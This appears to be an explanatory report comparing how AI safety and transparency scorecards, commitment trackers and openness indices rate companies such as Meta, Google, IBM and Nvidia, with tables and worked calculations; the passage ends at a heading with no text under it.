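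This answer deals well with the worry about financial interests but only partly with the worry about shared opinions. The institute selects the reviewers and the indicators, and its staff decide which evidence goes into the sheets. Several reviewers are also campaigners. David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, an organisation that lobbies for AI regulation. Nothing in the published biographies suggests that any of the seven reviewers thinks these risks are exaggerated. Including one or two sceptics would make the grades more convincing, particularly if the institute published each reviewer's grades.

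The objection is weaker in the domains that matter most for judging a release. Others besides this one advocacy group care whether a company tests for biological risks, lets outsiders check the results and sets thresholds in advance. The institute's staff match many of these indicators to provisions in the EU's code and in laws from California, New York and Illinois. The reviewers' sheets include these provisions, but the provisions don't determine the grades.

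Leaving out existential safety, the most contested domain, would not change Meta's overall grade of D+ or Google DeepMind's C. Meta's F in that domain stands for a score between 0 and just under 0.7, and Google DeepMind's D for one between 1.0 and just under 1.3. Without the domain, Meta's average would rise to between 1.44 and 1.58, and Google DeepMind's to between 2.15 and 2.21.

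## Trackers that check whether companies kept their promises

Promise trackers hold companies to standards they have publicly accepted, whereas the FLI panel sets its own. Researchers split a commitment into yes-or-no questions, then look for evidence that the company has done what it said. In 2023, for example, IBM told the White House it would limit access to model weights to people whose jobs require it. Researchers check whether IBM has published evidence that it does.

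### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed eight voluntary commitments in July 2023. IBM, Nvidia and six others signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked all 16 companies. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, two of the paper's four authors, also worked on the FMTI, which uses a similar method.

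The researchers turned the commitments into 30 indicators worth a point each. They considered only what companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, ignoring press reports and leaks. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, which was Gemini 1.0 for Google, Phi-4 for Microsoft, Llama 3.3 for Meta, Granite 3.0 for IBM and Nemotron-4 340B for Nvidia. All of these except Gemini belong to open-weight families. The study also puts IBM and Nvidia on the same scale, which none of the three main scorecards does.

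| Commitment | Indicators | Google | Microsoft | Meta | IBM | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find flaws) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sharing information on risks with companies and governments | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
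| Public reporting on abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Help with major social problems and public education | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 23 | 22 | 20 | 16 | 15 |
| Score | | 76.7% | 73.3% | 66.7% | 53.3% | 50% |

The average for all 16 companies was 53%. OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3%, and Apple the lowest, 13.3%.

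Only the commitment on public reporting requires companies to publish anything. A company could keep the other seven promises in private and get no points for them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider it fair to judge companies on public evidence because the promises were public and the companies say they support transparency. A low score therefore means that a company hasn't publicly shown that it kept its promises, though it may have.

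### How much the totals depend on the scoring rules

IBM and Nvidia got full credit by default on the commitment to mark AI-generated content, because their flagship models don't produce audio or images. Excluding that commitment lowers IBM's score to 46% (12 of 26 points) and Nvidia's to 42%, but Google's only to 73%.

The red-teaming scores are also less informative than they look. Nvidia earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in a public challenge in 2023, before it released the Nemotron model in the study. IBM had hired an outside company to attack Granite but missed the point because it didn't describe how the tests worked. The scores therefore don't show that outsiders tested Nemotron more thoroughly than Granite.

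Two authors scored every company independently and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 judgements, well below the 89.4% in the latest FMTI but well above the 50% or so expected from guessing. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the promises. One promise, for example, commits companies to "protecting children". Meta earned that point for working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The team gave credit for a helpful step even if the company also did something that worked against it.

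The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each scoring above 60%. Members averaged 74.4% and the other companies 40.7%. Membership earned points on two indicators about sharing information, but these were worth just under seven percentage points, so they explain only a small part of the gap. All six members also signed in the first round. Inflection, the only other company to do so, scored 36.7%, which suggests that signing early made little difference by itself.

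Meta argued that it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues counted that material as public reporting and gave credit for information sharing only if a company did something beyond public disclosure. This distinction is sensible because a company that discovers a new way around safeguards may need to warn other developers before making it public.

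One of the seven reporting indicators, on safety evaluations, matters particularly for open models. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had all published safety test results but did not earn the point because none of the tests covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Meta earned it with the model card for Llama 3.3. Meta did not earn a separate point because it described its adversarial tests without giving the results.

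### Promising to protect weights that anyone can download

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Wang and colleagues list eleven companies at 0%, including Meta, IBM and Nvidia. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the average as 22.9% because they award Palantir full marks by default for not developing frontier models. Counted that way, ten companies scored 0%.

Meta had said it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it was doing so. IBM and Nvidia sell security services to customers but don't clearly say that they protect their own models in the same way. Security was also the main reason Meta lost points in 2023, when the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge compared companies' safety policies with British government recommendations and gave Meta 48% and Google DeepMind 75%.

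The scorers seem to have been stricter with some companies than others. Cohere did not get the point for limiting access to model weights because its rule covered cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools but didn't mention weights. Google got the point for limiting access to necessary staff, although the published reason for its score doesn't mention weights either.

The study rated Meta, IBM and Nvidia on models whose weights are public. It effectively marked them down for not showing how they guard files that anyone can download, even though the commitment covers only "proprietary and unreleased" weights. Microsoft's flagship model is also open-weight, but the company earned two of the three points because it describes security controls for its AI technology in general.

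It would also be a mistake to give open-weight developers full marks by default, as the researchers did for Palantir. These developers still need to protect their models before release and any they keep closed. Meta, for example, keeps Muse Spark closed and rated it high-risk without its safeguards. Someone who stole its weights could run the model without Meta's filters and train away its refusals.

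The promise therefore matters more for Meta now than it did when Llama was its flagship. IBM, whose models are mainly open, has less to protect and has since described its protections to the FMTI team, while Meta has not. A better indicator for such companies would cover how they secure a model after training, while they decide whether to release it, and the models they don't release.

The two groups of companies signed slightly different promises. The July 2023 version, which Meta signed, applies to models more powerful than any released at the time, including GPT-4. The version for IBM and Nvidia applies to models more powerful than the company's own best. IBM's commitment could cover a fairly modest new Granite model, while Meta could have released its strongest model yet without the commitment applying. Wang and colleagues avoided this complication by scoring every company's flagship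 model.

### The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework

The commitments from the May 2024 summit in Seoul are easier to check because the companies promised to publish a specific document, a safety framework, by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, classifies the commitments as a private-sector proposal that nobody has enacted. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Four more joined later, including Nvidia.

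An early 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 11 of the 20 companies as having published such a policy. Seven, including Nvidia, had not. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published something else. IBM's was a summary of its existing AI governance practices, which METR did not count as a framework for managing severe risks. By December 2025, METR had added Nvidia, for a total of 12.

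In February 2025, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit that runs the Seoul Commitment Tracker, found that most of the original 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the promise. It credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing specific dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Meta appears on METR's list but fails the Midas Project's test because the two organisations check different things. METR records who has published a framework, and says that listing one doesn't mean endorsing it. The Midas Project compares each framework's contents with what the company promised, which is a better test of whether the company kept its word but requires more judgement.

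METR's own comparison shows how much published frameworks can differ. It covers nine common elements, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and conditions for halting deployment. The policies of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI contain all nine. Amazon's has eight, xAI's six and Nvidia's five. Nvidia's lacks both capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment, so a tracker that only counted published documents would overrate the company.

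Even a complete framework is useful only if the company follows it. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the pledges but complained that people paid almost no attention to whether companies were following their existing policies.

### IBM's missing framework

Eight American open-weight developers signed the Seoul commitments. METR's December 2025 list includes frameworks from all of them except IBM, which may have published one since then.

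IBM signed the commitments, even though it could argue that its models are too small to need a framework. Granite probably gives an attacker little help that larger open models don't already provide. But Nvidia published a framework despite stating that it isn't developing frontier models. IBM could write a short one that explains why it considers its current models safe to release and what model size or test result would lead it to test whether a model could help with weapons.

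The omission would matter less if IBM had published such tests. The risk results that earned it a point in the 2025 FMTI have no category for biological weapons or cyberattacks, and Wang and colleagues found no results on weapons of mass destruction in its technical report for Granite 3.0. IBM also earned the FMTI's point for disclosing risk thresholds, which is some evidence that it has considered when to hold back a model. But outsiders can't tell from the published tests whether Granite comes near a threshold for severe harm.

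### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman (2025) took a different approach on his website, AI Lab Watch. He listed actions that he thought AI companies should take, whether or not they had promised to, and collected public information on what they were doing. This let him rate companies such as DeepSeek, which had signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments. The scores for Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft in four of his categories were very low:

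| Category | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about risks | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning for dangerous abilities to appear soon | 26% | 0% | 1% |
| Preparing to prevent catastrophic misuse | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparing to protect weights and code | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Stein-Perlman's standards were extremely demanding. For the last category, he wanted companies to prepare for top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. Google DeepMind scored highest of the seven companies there, at 5%, so Meta's zero doesn't distinguish it from most of its competitors. The misuse category covers only models that people use through a company's servers, so it leaves out the main concern about open weights.

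When Stein-Perlman launched the 2025 version, he wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. A reader asked why it then displayed so many numbers. He replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute.

That may have been true, but the site depended on one person. In AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard*, he announced a companion site on companies' tests for dangerous capabilities and called it nearly the only analysis of its kind. He had stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch by September 2025, so its ratings predate Meta's second safety framework and all of the Muse models.

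### Promises that trackers miss

Promise trackers cover only companies that signed commitments. xAI never signed the White House commitments, so it has no score in the study by Wang and colleagues, while IBM signed and has a published score of 53.3%. Ai2 signed neither set of commitments. A reader who sees only the published scores could easily think worse of a company that kept half its promises than of one that made none.

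Trackers can also miss promises that companies have weakened or dropped, as several have done with their pledges to pause. Axios described the voluntary safety system as eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. If a company deletes a pledge, a tracker that checks only the current text won't mark the company down. Trackers need to keep the old versions and record what the company removed.

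The White House study is also dated, since its evidence stops at the end of 2024. But the team published its search scripts, its sources and a reason for every score, so other researchers could update it without starting again.

Companies could do much of this tracking themselves. Wang and colleagues suggest that they publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they did about each part of it. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its commitments to its actions. If Meta and IBM did the same, outsiders could check specific claims about how they protect unreleased weights, instead of having to give them a zero for disclosing nothing.

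## Why the same company is rated differently

IBM has the highest FMTI score on record, but it is the only one of six large American open-weight developers without a safety framework on METR's December 2025 list. Microsoft's results range from 0% to 73%. The latest scores for all six companies are below, and a blank means a company has no rating.

| Scorecard | Meta | Google | IBM | Nvidia | Microsoft | OpenAI |
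|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMTI, 2025 (out of 100) | 31 | 41 | 95 | | | 35 |
| SaferAI ratings, December 2025 | 21% | 20% | | 16% | 18% | 33% |
| FLI Index, Summer 2026 | D+ (1.32) | C (2.01) | | | | C (2.28) |
| White House commitments, to the end of 2024 | 66.7% | 76.7% | 53.3% | 50% | 73.3% | 83.3% |
| METR's nine framework elements, December 2025 | 9 | 9 | No framework | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| AI Lab Watch, sharing risk information, 2025 | 0% | 13% | | | 0% | 32% |

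SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the December figures are no longer its latest. The AI Lab Watch row covers only one of Stein-Perlman's rating categories.

Percentages from different scorecards are not comparable, because some standards are much harder to meet than others. Nvidia scored slightly below the middle on both the White House commitments (50%, against an average of 53%) and SaferAI's ratings (16%, against a median of 18%). Microsoft's policy contains all nine of the elements METR looks for, yet it scored only 18% from SaferAI, whose researchers also score how firm and detailed each commitment is.

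### IBM's full disclosure and missing plan

The FMTI team asked IBM to describe a model it had already built, while METR looks for a policy on severe risks, including those from models a company has yet to build. IBM could answer nearly every question about Granite 3.3 without deciding what it would do if a later model could help someone make a weapon.

A company may be able to earn the FMTI point for risk thresholds without addressing weapons or cyberattacks, because Wan and colleagues also count bias and unreliable answers as risks. IBM is one of seven companies that earned the point.

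IBM also looks better because some scorecards don't rate it. SaferAI rates only companies that have published a framework, so IBM gets no score where it might have got a very low one. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) panel did grade four companies without frameworks in Summer 2026. In the frameworks domain, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F, while Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. IBM would probably have received a similar grade, but FLI didn't include it. FLI chooses companies mainly for the capability of their models, using a public leaderboard called Arena, and IBM's small models are not near the top. Nvidia did publish a framework, but it has large gaps and received a poor score.

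### Google's and Meta's policies and practices

Google leads Meta on the FMTI, the FLI Index, the White House commitments and AI Lab Watch, where Google scored 20% overall and Meta scored 5%. Only SaferAI put Meta ahead, by two points in July 2025 and one in December. Stelling and colleagues say they score only the commitments in a company's framework, while the FLI panel and Stein-Perlman also consider safety research and model cards.

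The Future of Life Institute's grades from July 2025 support this explanation, because they came out in the same month as SaferAI's first scores for the two companies' frameworks. The institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Google 1.76 overall and Meta 1.06, but gave both a D+ for their safety frameworks. Google's lead came entirely from the other five domains, with roughly half from information sharing, where Google got a B and Meta a D.

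That December, however, the panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) gave Google a C+ for its framework and Meta another D+, while SaferAI scored the two companies only a point apart. The panel used SaferAI's criteria, so a difference in subject can't explain this gap. But its reviewers could weigh the criteria as they liked, and may have cared more about Google's detailed safeguards than about its vague wording. By Summer 2026 the grades were close again, at C and C-, after Meta had published a new framework and Google had weakened its pledge to pause. Which company's written policy rates higher seems to depend considerably on the reviewers and the date of the review.

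A company's practice can be better or worse than its policy. The FLI reviewers found that Google DeepMind had no explicit strategy for controlling very advanced AI, but they graded it above Meta on existential safety because of its research and its support for outside researchers. SaferAI's ratings leave out both of these.

On whistleblowing, the reviewers found that what had happened to employees at Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI was not consistent with the companies' policies, and they cited complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind. A scorecard that covers only written policy would not reflect these inconsistencies.

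### How the choice of weights changes the order

The FMTI has ten indicators on a model's risks and the measures taken against them, and they account for a tenth of the total score. Scoring companies on these ten alone changes the order:

| Company | FMTI total | Rank of 13 | Risks and model mitigations, out of 10 | Rank of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 | 7 | 2 (tied) |
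| Google | 41 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Meta | 31 | 9 | 1 | 9 (tied) |

Google drops two places and Meta stays ninth, now tied with Mistral. Google leads Meta by only two points, or by one point without the indicator on protecting weights from theft, which is a poor fit for open models.

OpenAI gains the most. To see how much weight risk needs before OpenAI overtakes Google, let *w* be the share of the total that depends on the ten risk indicators:

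score = *w* × (share of the 10 risk points) + (1 − *w*) × (share of the other 90 points)

OpenAI earned 70% of the risk points and 31.1% of the others, while Google earned 30% and 42.2%. Their total scores are equal when *w*, the weight given to the risk indicators, is about 0.22. The published index uses 0.10, which puts Google ahead, but someone who thinks the risk indicators deserve a quarter of the total would rank OpenAI above Google. No choice of *w* puts Meta above Google, because Google did better on both parts.

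No weighting of the domains would put Meta ahead in the FLI Index either, because Google has the higher grade in all six. Meta's lead in the SaferAI ratings does depend on the weighting. Google is seven percentage points ahead on risk treatment, which covers safeguards, and Meta is ahead by one to six points on each of the other three dimensions. If risk treatment counted for a third of the total instead of a quarter, with the rest split evenly, Google would be narrowly ahead.

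### Different models, dates and levels of participation

The scorecards assess different Meta models and policies. The researchers who checked the White House commitments looked at Llama 3.3 and the FMTI team at Llama 4, both open models, while the FLI panel looked at Muse Spark, which is closed. SaferAI's score of 21% is for Meta's first safety framework and the FLI panel's C- is for the second, so those two ratings could differ simply because Meta had written a better policy.

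But timing seems to have little effect on the order of Meta and Google. Both companies gained about a quarter of a grade point between the Summer 2025 and Summer 2026 editions of the FLI Index. Google led Meta by 0.70 at the start and 0.69 at the end, though the gap widened to 0.98 in between.

Participation doesn't explain the two companies' order either. Both wrote their own FMTI reports and answered the 2026 FLI survey, though one may have put more effort into its answers. Participation matters more for Nvidia and Microsoft. They declined to take part in the FMTI, but SaferAI could rate their published frameworks without their help.

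### Shared evidence between scorecards

Several of the scorecards were not produced independently, so when they give a company the same poor result, this is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent scorecards. The Future of Life Institute takes its indicators on safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also gave the institute the evidence behind SaferAI's own ratings. For existential safety, the institute starts from AI Lab Watch's list of technical research and adds newer work and missing companies. Two of the institute's nine indicators on current harms are HELM Safety and HELM AIR, benchmarks from the Stanford centre that hosts the FMTI.

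The size of this overlap can be estimated. Safety frameworks make up one of six equally weighted domains. If a reviewer also weighted the indicators within each domain equally, the research list would count for a quarter of another domain and the two Stanford benchmarks for two-ninths of a third. The shared material would then account for

(1 + 1/4 + 2/9) / 6 ≈ 25%

of the overall grade. The real share varies between reviewers, who set their own weights, and between companies. Meta's is lower than this because the grading sheets contain no benchmark results for Muse Spark.

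The reviewers award their own grades, but SaferAI's opinions may still influence them. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), an evidence sheet for the July 2025 edition, lists SaferAI's scores for overall governance, including 16% for Google and 15% for Meta. A reviewer who had just read those figures might well hesitate to grade the two companies far apart. Similar grades from the panel would then partly reflect SaferAI's judgement.

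The FMTI and the FLI Index are more independent of each other. Both have a link to Stanford, but they share little evidence because the Stanford benchmarks test how models behave, while the FMTI scores what companies disclose. Both indexes published new results in December 2025. Across the seven companies they both rated, their rank correlation is 0.71, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. xAI is the main exception, ranking last of the seven on the FMTI and fourth on the FLI Index.

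A correlation based on seven companies is very uncertain, and the FLI Index doesn't cover IBM, whose ratings might have differed most between the two scorecards. Still, the scorecards probably agree on Google and Meta for partly separate reasons, since Google would stay ahead of Meta on the FLI Index even without the domain that uses SaferAI's criteria.

A weakness of all the scorecards is that they depend heavily on what companies say about themselves. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true. The FMTI team doesn't audit companies' answers either. If a company published false test results in a model card, its FMTI score and its FLI grade could both rise, and the agreement between them would make the false claim look more credible.

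### What would validate a score

A scorecard on safety would be more convincing if companies with high scores later caused less harm, or if their models did better in tests run by third parties. None of the three main scorecards includes such a check in its method. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could become substantially safer by copying their competitors' best commitments, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction", but they don't test that assumption.

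The FMTI needs a different check because it claims to measure transparency, not safety. Auditors could compare a sample of companies' answers with internal records. A high score would then show that a company had told the public a lot and that what it said was true.

Incidents are a difficult test. The FLI panel already counts past incidents in its grades, so only incidents after an edition's cut-off date can test that edition's grades. Companies with more users will also tend to have more incidents, and outsiders can't calculate a fair rate without detailed usage figures. With open weights, it may be impossible to tell whose model an attacker used.

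Catastrophes are too rare to help much in testing whether the scores are accurate. If six companies with good scores each had a 1% chance of causing one in a given year, and six with bad scores each had a 2% chance, the twelve together would cause one about every five and a half years on average. It would take many decades to show that the second group was more dangerous, even though its risk was twice as high.

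The FLI grades allow a rough comparison between companies' written safety frameworks and their current harms, a domain that includes safety benchmark results. In Summer 2026, the three companies with the best grades for frameworks also had the three best grades for current harms. The pattern did not hold among the other companies. Z.ai and Alibaba, which have no frameworks, each got a C- for current harms, while Meta got a D- and xAI an F, though both have published frameworks. This is weak evidence either way, because the same panel graded both domains and the grades for current harms also reflect lawsuits and military contracts.

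Tests by a separate organisation would be better. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, launched a ranking of how secure models' safeguards are. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), researchers tested four leading models under identical conditions to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to make each one reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. This cost measures the safeguards themselves, regardless of what the company has written about them.

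Four models are too few to validate a scorecard, though. Even if its scores were unrelated to security, there would be a 1 in 24 chance that the two rankings matched exactly. A larger study could include Llama, Granite and Nemotron without permission from Meta, IBM or Nvidia, because the weights are public.

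## Whether companies that release weights are more open about risk

In the 2025 FMTI, companies with open flagship models disclosed more than companies with closed ones, but they did not disclose more about risk. Stanford CRFM reports that the five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed-weight ones overall and in each group of indicators (upstream, model and downstream). Averaging the final scores gives 50.0 for the open developers and 34.9 for the closed ones.

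Open developers also scored higher on average in the two earlier editions, though the gap was smaller in 2024 than in 2023. In both editions, the top company's flagship model was open. But much of the 2025 gap comes from IBM, which scored 95. Without IBM, the open average falls to 38.8. The median open developer, DeepSeek, scored 32, below the closed median of 37.

Thirteen companies are too few to support a firm conclusion, and chance could easily produce a gap of this size. If the five "open" labels were assigned at random, 199 of the 1,287 possible combinations, about 15%, would give the "open" group a lead at least as large as the real one. The 13 are also not a random sample. The team chose prominent developers, and ten others that it contacted, including Nvidia and Microsoft, have no score.

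### Where open developers lead

Wan and colleagues publish each company's score by topic, which makes it possible to compare the two groups on risk alone. The percentages below are averages calculated from those scores:

| Topic | Indicators | Open (5 companies) | Closed (8 companies) | Open without IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | 12 | 52% | 18% | 40% |
| Computing power | 9 | 40% | 17% | 25% |
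| Model information | 4 | 80% | 12.5% | 75% |
| Risks | 5 | 40% | 27.5% | 25% |
| Model mitigations | 5 | 32% | 40% | 20% |
| Post-deployment monitoring | 7 | 40% | 45% | 25% |
| Downstream mitigations | 5 | 64% | 82.5% | 55% |

Open developers are far ahead on information about the model itself, with or without IBM. They lead on risks only when IBM is included. Closed developers lead on the last three topics, even with IBM in the open group.

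The topic scores also cast doubt on the claim that open developers lead in every group of indicators. Scores are published for six downstream topics, which include 33 of the 36 downstream indicators. On these, closed developers average 16.4 points and open ones 15.8, so open developers could lead on the downstream indicators overall only if they did clearly better on the remaining three indicators, which cover accountability. The team may have made its comparison before the last round of scoring, because its paper gives an average of 82.5 for IBM and AI21 Labs and 25.3 for the other three open developers, whereas the final scores give 80.5 and 29.7.

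To combine the topics on risk, the percentages have to be turned back into points. Risks and model mitigations have five indicators each, so a point is worth 20%. Post-deployment monitoring has seven, so a point is worth about 14%. Meta's scores of 20%, 0% and 29% therefore come to

(0.20 × 5) + (0 × 5) + (0.29 × 7) ≈ 3 points out of 17.

These 17 indicators are most of the index's twenty on risk. The same calculation for every company gives:

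| Open flagship | Points out of 17 | Closed flagship | Points out of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 16 | OpenAI | 12 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | Anthropic | 11 |
| Meta | 3 | Writer | 10 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | Amazon | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | Google | 6 |
| | | Mistral | 4 |
| | | Midjourney | 0 |
| | | xAI | 0 |
| **Average** | **6.4** | **Average** | **6.5** |

The two groups' average risk scores are practically the same. With the best company removed from each group, the open developers average 4.0 without IBM and the closed developers average 5.7 without OpenAI. When the same test is applied to total scores, removing IBM and Writer, the open developers still lead by 38.8 to 29.6, so their overall lead is less fragile than any lead on risk.

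One of the 17 indicators, which gives a point for describing how a company protects its weights from theft, puts open developers at a disadvantage. Wan and colleagues name which companies earned most of the other mitigation points. Subtracting those points from the totals shows that two of the five open developers earned the point for theft protection, compared with six of the eight closed ones. Without this indicator, open developers average 6.0 points out of 16 and closed developers average 5.75, which is still no real difference.

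### Why weights reveal the model but not its risks

Developers earn a point for releasing the weights, and doing so makes several other points easier to earn because the files reveal the model's size and structure. This probably explains why all five open developers earned at least three of the four points for model information, while six of the eight closed developers earned none.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal its training data. Open developers outscored closed ones on data acquisition mostly because of IBM and AI21 Labs, which earned 23 of the open group's 31 points. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba together earned 22% of the points available to them, not much more than the closed developers' 18%.

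Whether or not a company releases its weights, reporting on risk takes separate work, because somebody has to run the tests, write up the results and get permission to publish them. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four published risk results at release: AI21 Labs and IBM, which are open, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which are closed. Those four and Amazon named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks.

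Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason for the difference. Good capability results help sell a model, while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits from people the model harms. Open developers have the same reason as closed ones to withhold risk results, and may have a stronger one, since they couldn't withdraw a model if a published result caused alarm.

### Business customers, self-written reports and company size

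Openness is not the only difference between the two groups. The most important of the others is probably who buys the product. Wan and colleagues classify a company as enterprise-focused if it sells access to its model over its own servers but has no consumer app for it on Google's Play Store. AI21 Labs and IBM meet this definition among the open developers, and Amazon and Writer among the closed ones. Dividing the companies this way changes the comparison considerably:

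| Type of company | Measure | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise-focused | Total score, out of 100 | 80.5 | 55.5 |
| Enterprise-focused | Risk indicators, out of 17 | 13.5 | 9.5 |
| All others | Total score, out of 100 | 29.7 | 28.0 |
| All others | Risk indicators, out of 17 | 1.7 | 5.5 |

Among companies that sell partly or mainly to consumers, the open developers' lead in the total score almost disappears, and they are well behind on risk. Some of these averages cover only two or three companies, so they can't establish that having business customers causes the difference. IBM and AI21 Labs are both open and enterprise-focused, so the scores can't show whether openness or a focus on business customers explains the lead.

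Self-written reports explain little of the gap between open and closed developers, because similar shares of each wrote one (three of the five open developers and four of the eight closed ones). Open developers average higher both among companies that wrote reports (64.0 to 46.8) and among those that didn't (29.0 to 23.0).

Company size explains even less. The paper reports that established technology firms scored 46.4 on average and start-ups 35.6, but the final scores average 41.0 and 40.4. Both groups also include open and closed developers.

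### What the American companies add

Only two American companies in the index, IBM and Meta, had flagship models with open weights. IBM scored 95 and Meta scored 31, so their average of 63 isn't representative of either. Two companies with scores this far apart are not enough to estimate a correlation between openness and transparency. On the 17 risk indicators, IBM did better than all seven closed American developers, while Meta did better than only Midjourney and xAI.

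Nvidia would be a useful third case, but it has no FMTI score. It matched IBM on public reporting in the study of the White House commitments and did poorly in SaferAI's ratings. It publishes a good deal about its models but has not committed to any test result that would stop it from releasing one.

Meta's framework for severe risks is more complete than Nvidia's, but Meta published hardly any risk results for Llama 4. A company can evidently have a fairly complete plan without reporting what happened when it applied the plan to a particular model.

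SaferAI's ratings are a poor way to compare open-weight developers with closed ones, because most of the large American companies it rates have released the weights of some model. Anthropic, whose flagship is closed, scored higher than Meta and Nvidia in 2025, but it is only one company and may differ from them in many ways besides its release policy.

### Openness as a matter of degree

Dividing companies into open and closed treats Meta and IBM as equally open, although IBM also released its training code and uses a much more permissive licence. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes openness as a spectrum and cites research that found 98 distinct concepts of it across fields. Three rating systems try to measure where a model falls on that spectrum.

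White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, sort models into three classes according to which of 17 components the developer has released:

| Class | What the developer has to release |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, test results, model card, and a data card summarising the training data |
| II, Open Tooling | All of the above, plus code for training, running and testing the model, the test data, and supporting software |
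| I, Open Science | All of the above, plus the training data, the code that prepared it, a research paper, and weights saved during training |

Almost every component also needs an open licence. A restrictive licence on a single required component keeps the model out of the class, no matter how much else the company publishes. The training data in Class I is an exception, because developers may release it under any licence or none.

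Meta's Llama 4 would presumably not reach even Class III, since it has no technical report and White and colleagues rejected Llama 2's licence as too restrictive. The conditions on Muse Spark Open would cause the same problem. IBM's Granite has a suitable licence, but some of its training data isn't public, which rules out Class I. Ai2's Olmo, with its published data and code, comes closest to the top class. These are readings of the rules, not official ratings, and an IBM employee helped write the framework.

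The European Open Source AI Index gives partial credit instead. According to Radboud University's *Current resources*, a small team of academics and volunteers maintains the index and collects information on openness, licensing and EU regulation. An earlier table of the same kind, published with *Rethinking open source generative AI*, gave each component one point if it was open, half a point if it was partially open and zero if it was closed.

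The European Open Source AI Index ranks models by openness. It places Olmo and Llama 3.3 at opposite ends of its scale, on the grounds that very little about Llama is open except its weights. Olmo 3 was near the top in August 2026. IBM's Granite 4.0 ranks above Google's Gemma 3.

The third system is the Openness Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched in December 2025. It has the most explicit scoring. A model gets between zero and three points for each of six things:

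- access to the weights
- the licence for the weights
- access to the training data
- the licence for that data
- disclosure of technical methods
- release of training code

Each data score is the average of the scores for pre-training data and post-training data. The total, out of 18, is converted to a scale of 0 to 100. Olmo 3 has the highest score so far, with 16 points, or 89 out of 100. It loses two points only because the licence for its data requires users to credit the source.

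Nvidia comes next among American developers. Nemotron Nano 9B v2 gets 12 points in Artificial Analysis's scoring rules, for a score of 67. By November 2026, the newer Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had 15 points on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, for a score of 83. Its component scores imply that the three extra points came from a freer licence for the weights and the release of complete training code. Nvidia still doesn't share all of its data.

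Meta's Llama 3.3 gets full marks for access to its weights but one point for the licence, one for data and two for technical methods. That makes seven points, or 39 out of 100, before any credit for code. Google's Gemini models get nothing on most components, so their score must be close to the lowest, 6. The published rules contain no scores for Gemma.

IBM's position is less clear. Artificial Analysis' *Granite 4.2 8B* lists the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which would earn all six points for access and licensing of the weights. But no Granite model is among the 15 most open on the Openness Index, all of which score at least 83. This is probably because IBM describes its training data in detail without releasing all of it. Developers can earn points on the FMTI for such descriptions, but the higher marks on the Openness Index require data that people can download.

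### Whether the most open developers document risk

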